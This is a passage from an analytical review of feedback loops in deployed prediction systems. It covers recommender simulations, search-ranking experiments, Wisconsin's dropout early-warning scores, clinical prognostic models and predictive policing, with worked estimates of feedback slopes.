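Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, isolated the effect of retraining by comparing a system that retrained every round with one that trained only once. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item. When the system trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike and then recovered. When it retrained every round, their choices grew steadily more alike than under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, and the users got no corresponding benefit. The users who lost the most tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

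Two assumptions make this result easier to obtain. The first is that users choose the item in second place only if it is about 1.7 times as appealing as the one in first place. The second is that users already know, on average, 98 percent of the value they would get from an item. The recommender can give them almost no new information, so it can help or harm them only through the order of the list. A simulation in which people discover items they did not know they would like might show larger benefits.

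### Tastes and supply that move

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests change with what they click. Clicking an item raises a user's interest in it by a small amount δ, and passing over it lowers that interest by δ. Users usually click items they like and pass over items they dislike, so both likes and dislikes become extreme. Four of the five algorithms tested soon narrowed their recommendations to the five most self-reinforcing items. Showing items at random also drove interests to extremes, but much more slowly.

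These extremes follow from the assumption about users. The model has no equivalent of boredom, so interest in a self-reinforcing item has no ceiling. Jiang and colleagues draw δ at random from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items a click makes the user like the item less, and interest in those items should hover around a neutral level. This conflicts with their statement that interest in every item in the simulation runs to an extreme.

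Exploration, which cures exposure bias, can make this kind of drift worse. Jiang and colleagues found that adding random noise to a recommender that already had accurate information about the user's interests could speed up the drift by uncovering the most self-reinforcing items. A bandit algorithm that tries every new item first slowed the drift, especially in large catalogues. With 10,000 items and five on each page, that algorithm needs 2,000 rounds to show every item once. Jiang and colleagues prefer to keep adding items and limit how often a user sees each one, but this works only if new items arrive at a steady rate or faster.

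People may also have fixed tastes that they have yet to discover. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, model a consumer who estimates their own tastes by least squares from what a platform offers. Suppose a playlist always pairs two musicians, one worth 3 to a listener and the other worth 1. A listener who credits each with 2 expects 4 from every pairing and gets 4, so nothing corrects the mistake. Because the error is in the user's beliefs, a platform that retrained perfectly on that user's choices would inherit it. Della Lena and colleagues prove that when a platform does not know the consumer's tastes, bundles built around already popular combinations slow the consumer's learning the most. Bundles that break up the usual combinations speed it up.

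None of these simulations lets creators respond to what succeeds. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on data about their customers' behaviour, but the new items in the researchers' model arrive in the same mix whatever users choose. If creators did respond, the feedback slope would increase. For example, if b is 0.8 with a fixed catalogue, and a forecast that is one minute lower eventually leads creators to make videos that hold viewers for 0.3 minutes less, the long-run slope is 1.1 and the loop is unstable. An estimate from a few weeks of data would still be 0.8.

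### Language models as users and as recommenders

Newer simulations replace the formula for user behaviour with a language model. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated about 5,000 customers for office products and 20,000 for toys, each with a profile that the language model Qwen3-8B wrote from a real purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, each customer saw five products and chose one, and the recommender then retrained.

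They compared two conventional recommenders, which score every product separately, with two generative ones, which write out a product's code piece by piece, starting with a broad category. The table gives the average overlap between two customers' lists in the last round (1 means identical lists) and the Gini coefficient of how often each toy appeared.

| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first and last round |
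|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60, 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57, 0.76 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90, 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow people's choices less than other recommenders do. The results for office products support this. An overlap of 0.223 means two customers' lists of five share about 1.8 products, compared with about 0.6 for OneRec. The results for toys are mixed, because OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems concentrated on a small set of toys from the start.

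The generative systems also concentrated their recommendations in fewer categories, which product counts can fail to show. The ten most common coarse categories accounted for 27 percent of TIGER's office recommendations in the first round and 87 percent in the last. Larger models narrowed less. At the end of the toy simulation, the largest version of OneRec, with three billion parameters, still used 233 of the 256 codes at the finest level, while the smallest used 70.

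The simulated customers had to buy one of the five products even if none appealed to them, so every list led to a purchase that made it seem successful. Every five rounds, the language model also rewrote each customer's profile based on recent choices. The results therefore reflect both exposure bias and changing tastes, and the contribution of each can't be determined without a run in which profiles stayed fixed. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, did not check the customers against real behaviour, and warn against reading the numbers as estimates of real effects.

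In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) used language models in the recommender and varied how much of the new data came from real people. In one test on film ratings, they treated every recommended film as one the user had watched. Over five periods, recall (the share of users' actual later choices that the system recommended) fell by up to 6 percent. When real viewing made up half of the new data, recall rose by 24 percent.

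The share of new data copied from the recommender corresponds to b, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. However, data from real viewing also reflects users' latest interests, which would improve any recommender, with or without a feedback loop. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically for shops where AI agents choose on people's behalf. In these shops, the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on the share of the data that reflects people's own preferences.

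### Remedies and their costs

Propensity weighting tries to correct the data after collection by weighting each observation by one divided by the probability that the platform would show that item to that user. Suppose a film service has 1,000 science-fiction fans and 1,000 other users, and that 80 percent of the fans and 20 percent of the others would like a certain film. The true average is 50 percent. If the service shows the film to 900 fans and 100 others, 74 percent of viewers like it. Weighting each fan's rating by 1/0.9 and each of the others' by 1/0.1 restores the 50 percent.

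Weighting makes the estimate noisier because the 100 ratings from the others now carry half the total weight. The 1,000 ratings are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. If the service shows the film to 99 percent of the fans and 1 percent of the others, that number falls to about 40. If it never shows the film to the others, weighting can't make up for their missing ratings. Weighting therefore requires some exploration first, which a platform that always shows the highest-scoring items doesn't provide. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users better off and less alike at the same time.

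Krauth and colleagues propose a causal adjustment that also reweights the training data. Past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the model's predictions, so the platform needs to know only how likely it was to recommend each item given the data it had at the time. The platform can log these probabilities, whereas some earlier corrections had to estimate them from a long period of observation. In their simulations, the adjustment improved recommendations more than earlier methods did, and it could reduce homogenisation where the feedback loop had caused it. It also works despite some gaps that make ordinary weighting fail, such as those created by a rule against recommending the same film twice. But it assumes that tastes stay fixed, and it cannot supply ratings for a film that nobody has seen.

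Choice models are another way to correct for exposure bias. They account for which alternatives were on the page, since a click is stronger evidence of preference when the alternatives were appealing. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls a model resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of exposure does not affect its eventual ranking, and notes that this ranking may still be wrong for other reasons. An earlier proof that choice models remove the bias assumes that the model matches how people choose, which a platform can rarely verify.

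### How much the assumed user decides

Barlacchi and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of behavioural model significantly changes a simulation's predictions about diversity. The examples above support this, since users with fixed tastes recover when the system shows them something else, while users whose interest grows with every click do not. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), some users notice their opinions drifting and use the platform less, which weakens the feedback loop without any change to the algorithm.

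Defenders of recommendation systems can reply that these simulations build the problem into their assumptions and leave out most of what limits it, including search, boredom, word of mouth and rival platforms. They can also say that some similarity between users' choices is a sign of success, since even Chaney and colleagues' ideal recommender leads people with similar tastes to the same items. And the realistic alternative to a recommender is often a bestseller list, which also concentrates demand.

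The reply is stronger against predictions of how narrow people's choices will become than against exposure bias, because the example with videos A and B assumes only that people cannot click on what they do not see. Comparisons of algorithms on the same simulated users are also more reliable than the absolute numbers, although the toy and office results show that even the ranking of the algorithms can change with the catalogue. Experiments on live platforms have also found effects in both directions.

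## Measurements from systems in use

In a simulation, the designer decides how viewers respond to a ranking. Measuring the feedback slope b in a real system requires changing a forecast, holding everything else fixed and recording how far the outcome moves. A company can do this with its own model. Outside researchers can usually only change or observe a later step, such as the position of a search result or the label a school sees. The field studies described here measure effects on clicks and graduation in this way. None of them reports b, although one allows a rough estimate.

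### Search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how a search result's position affects clicks, without needing Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged each page of search results before the user saw it, picking the arrangement at random for every search. From September 2023 to January 2024 they collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 volunteers. About 99 percent of the clicks were on Google and the rest were on Bing.

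| Change to the page | Result that loses clicks | Loss in percentage points | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first and second swapped | First | 19 | 44% |
| Google, first and third swapped | First | 27 | 63% |
| Google, second and third swapped | Second | 6 | 39% |
| Bing, first and second swapped | First | 26 | 53% |
| Google, first and second swapped, with ads and shopping boxes added | First | 25 | 66% |

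The last row covers only searches that bring up a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total, and the Bing figure rests on about 500 clicks. Because the extension chose arrangements at random, the arrangement must have caused the differences. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so the effect could be larger or smaller for the general public. However, in its case against Google, the European Commission reported a similar loss in Britain for a two-place drop.

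We can use these numbers to separate a result's appeal from the effect of its position. Google's first result normally gets 43 percent of clicks and the second about 15 percent, a ratio of 2.8. When the first result moves to second place, it gets 24 percent, about 1.6 times as many clicks as the usual second result. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from being on top. The 1.6 is probably a little too high, because the usual second result has a stronger competitor above it. A model trained on raw clicks would greatly overestimate the difference in appeal between the two results. The factor of 1.8 is close to the 1.7 that Chaney and colleagues assumed in their simulation of recommendations.

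Position affects clicks more than appeal does here, so a wrong order can produce clicks that seem to support it. In every arrangement the researchers tried, the result they put first got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would have kept any of these orders, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call them all close to performatively stable. Google's own order seems to be the best of them, because its first result gets more clicks in first place than the others do there.

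The experiment was designed to measure "performative power", which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner defined in *Performative Power* (2022) as the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. The effect of any single change is a lower bound, so moving the first result down two places shows that Google's power over clicks on that result is at least 0.27. *Performative Power* also derives a lower bound from an earlier observational study of search advertisements, in which the top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, an increase of 21 percent.

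Performative power differs from the feedback slope. A search engine could have high performative power and a local slope of zero, as with the earlier page of videos, whose order stayed the same when the forecasts changed slightly. Estimating b from these clicks would also require knowing how Google's forecasts determine positions.

Power is more useful to regulators than b. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which a rival site gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page cuts clicks on those positions by about 53 percent, Google can redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic.

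An earlier field experiment, *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018), tested recommendations instead of rankings. The researchers used a Firefox extension to replace the browser's new tab page and switched each participant between four versions in five-day blocks. Recommendations strongly reduced exploratory browsing. If people explore less on their own, a larger share of their choices comes from the recommender, which raises b in the simulations of recommendation systems.

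Both experiments observed one round of influence, from the page to the user's behaviour. Neither followed a platform as it retrained on the clicks.

### Early-warning scores in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's probability of finishing high school on time. A useful warning should be self-defeating because it prompts the school to help the student graduate, so b should be negative.

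Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. The warning system sorted students well. On-time graduation was nearly 97 percent among those it labelled low risk, 83 percent among those at moderate risk and below 70 percent among those at high risk. But this comparison can't establish whether the warnings helped, since high-risk students would have graduated less often anyway.

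The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the cut-offs. For most students, the label was "high" below a score of about 75.5 percent, "moderate" from there to about 81.5 percent, and "low" above that. Students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 are nearly alike, but their schools saw different labels. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause.

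On-time graduation was 4.8 percentage points higher just below the high-risk cut-off than just above it (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the moderate-risk cut-off, the jump was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. A large effect is also possible, since 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

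People who cite the study have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Farina and Perdomo present it as empirical evidence of a jump at the cut-off, while Perdomo's doctoral thesis, *Performative Prediction: Theory and Practice* (2023), says that the scores "are not performative". Both claims are more certain than the interval justifies. In the published version of the study, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) still conclude only that the system may have raised graduation rates but may also have had no effect.

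Even a precise estimate of the jump would not settle whether the programme worked. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-offs, who may respond differently from those with very low scores. Counsellors may also have spent less time with moderate-risk students in order to help high-risk ones. In that case, a jump of 4.8 points could consist of a 2.4-point gain for one group and a 2.4-point loss for the other, with no overall benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did.

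A randomised trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe avoids the problem of the cut-offs. It covered 73 schools with about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and about half of the schools introduced an early-warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A year is too short to observe most of the effect on graduation.

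The Wisconsin figures allow a rough estimate of b. If the state had lowered every score by one percentage point, about 940 students would have moved from moderate to high risk and about 1,370 from low to moderate, judging by the number close to each cut-off. Given the estimated effects of these moves, about 75 more students would have graduated, or 0.035 percent of the 215,000. The slope for the average forecast is therefore about −0.04. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the interval runs from roughly −0.08 to +0.01.

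This calculation leaves out any effect of the score, as opposed to the label, and assumes that schools could help the extra students as effectively as the others. The researchers also excluded districts that did not use the system, so the slope in the remaining districts would be somewhat steeper, but still far from −1, where retraining on the last batch starts to fail. Most students are far from a cut-off, so a small change in their forecasts does not change what schools see. For the few at a cut-off, the response jumps, so no single slope describes it.

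The scores were far too pessimistic, probably just because the model was badly calibrated. Among White students with a score of about 35 percent, for example, about 80 percent graduated. Strong feedback would also produce this pattern, because schools would have helped most of the flagged students to graduate. But an effect of about 5 points, or even the 11.6 at the top of the interval, is much too small to explain a gap of 45 points. The miscalibration also differed by race. Non-White students with the same 80 percent graduation rate had scores of about 60 percent, so a school working from the lowest score upwards would have reached them later.

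The state retrained its models every year, but feedback took years to reach them because an eighth-grader's graduation outcome is known only four or five years later. The model for 2020–21 used students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The state has scores only from 2013–14 onwards, so two of those five cohorts predate them. On that schedule, the first model trained entirely on students with scores would have been the one for 2022–23. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, early in the next school year, after a decade of use.

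### Clinical models that succeed or do harm

In medicine, a model's accuracy after deployment can be misleading about whether it helps patients. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, the ones radiation helps.

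Suppose that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20 percent. Average survival then drops from 50 to 40 percent, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of harmful models could also rise by more than 0.1.

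A rising AUC can also mean that a model is helping patients. If a hospital previously treated nobody and now treats the patients with the best outlook, those patients live longer, which widens the gap in survival between them and the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in their simplest setting, with two groups of patients and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, three facts are enough to determine whether the model did harm: whether the outcome is desirable, which of these policies was in place, and whether the AUC rose or fell. They do not recommend this as a substitute for a trial.

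They also prove that a model whose probabilities are right both before and after deployment cannot have improved treatment. If 40 percent of patients with a 40 percent forecast survived before deployment, and 40 percent still survive when doctors act on the forecast, then acting on it changed nothing. The proof covers only a single fixed model. A retrained model can be right about the data it now produces and still have changed many outcomes during retraining, as any stable forecast does when b is not zero.

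When doctors treat the patients a model rates as highest risk, successful treatment makes the model look less accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of septic shock. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on these patients, its forecasts may drop below the alarm threshold, and similar patients in the next batch go into shock untreated. This is the alternation that cut-offs cause in last-batch retraining, and it would leave every second batch of patients without treatment.

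In their other example, the forecast is self-fulfilling. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance. These patients no longer get the machine, they die, and the retrained model forecasts a zero percent chance. If better machines would later have saved 30 percent of them, forecasts of 0 and 30 percent would both be self-confirming, but retraining would never move the forecast from 0 to 30.

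These examples are hypothetical. The best figures on retraining come from a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, who combined records of 130,000 critical-care admissions with assumptions about how doctors respond to a model and how much their treatments help. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that the specificity of a model predicting death fell by 9 to 39 percent after retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the retrained model raised more false alarms. No updating method the researchers tried maintained performance in every scenario.

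The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the claim that these findings "extend to predictive models in general". The mechanism does apply to other models, but the size of the loss depends on the assumptions about doctors and treatments. For example, a model that doctors mostly ignored would hardly change its own training data.

Measuring the effect in a hospital requires following a real model through deployment and retraining. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, including how predictions affect clinicians' actions and the outcomes that become training labels.

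One remedy, which *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. On the straight line this lowers b, but it requires some patients whose outcomes were not influenced. A hospital that has refused ECMO to every transplant patient for five years has such patients only in its old records. Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test, in which some hospitals or teams use the model and others do not. The trial would show whether the model helps patients, and the groups without it would supply data that its predictions had not influenced for the next retraining.

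### Predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) showed how such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhood regardless of the true crime rates. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, so the records have the same exposure bias as data from recommendation systems.

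Suppose neighbourhood A has 10 percent more crime than neighbourhood B, and police divide their patrols in proportion to the crimes they have discovered. If a share θ of patrols goes to A, the share of discovered crimes that come from A is

T(θ) = 1.1θ / (1.1θ + 1 − θ)

Sending all patrols to A and sending all patrols to B are both self-confirming. The slope of T is 1/1.1, or 0.91, at all-A and 1.1 at all-B, so only all-A is E-stable. The system eventually sends all patrols to A, although dividing them in proportion to crime would send 52 percent there. If the two crime rates are equal, T(θ) = θ and chance early on determines where the division settles.

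How fast this happens depends on the training schedule. If the system trains only on the latest batch, B's share of patrols falls to a tenth of its earlier value in about 24 rounds once most patrols are in A. If it pools all past records, the same drop requires the records to grow by a factor of 10^11. With such a small difference in crime, the runaway in a pooled system is extremely slow.

Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback but does not remove it. In the example, if half of the records came from residents, A's share of patrols would settle at about 55 percent, close to the correct 52. They also proposed counting a discovered crime less when it occurs in a heavily patrolled area. With the right weights, the recorded shares match the true crime rates no matter how the police divide their patrols, so b falls to zero.

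Ensign and colleagues proved mathematically that the runaway loop occurs in their model and simulated it with crime figures from Oakland, California, but they did not follow a police department through successive retrainings. They also assumed that patrols do not deter crime. If patrols do, the true crime rate would fall where more police were sent, which would counteract the loop.

### What a measurement of traffic or credit would need

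Traffic is the standard example of negative feedback, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it as an illustration and don't give a measured slope. A navigation company could measure one by adding two minutes to its forecast delay for a road on randomly chosen mornings. If the actual delay on those mornings fell by half a minute, b would be −0.25. The company would have to randomise by morning rather than by driver, because drivers who saw different forecasts would still share the same traffic jam. It would also have to leave each change in place long enough for drivers to react.

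The credit-scoring simulation by Lee and Zrnic used real people's records but assumed how applicants respond to a score. In practice, a forecast of default can affect the outcome through the interest rate, since a borrower who looks risky pays more each month and may default as a result. A lender could estimate this effect by varying the rate slightly at random among similar borrowers. But it never observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it would also have to approve a few applicants, chosen at random, whom it would normally reject. Those loans would cost money, but without them the lender couldn't check the model's predictions for the people it rejects.
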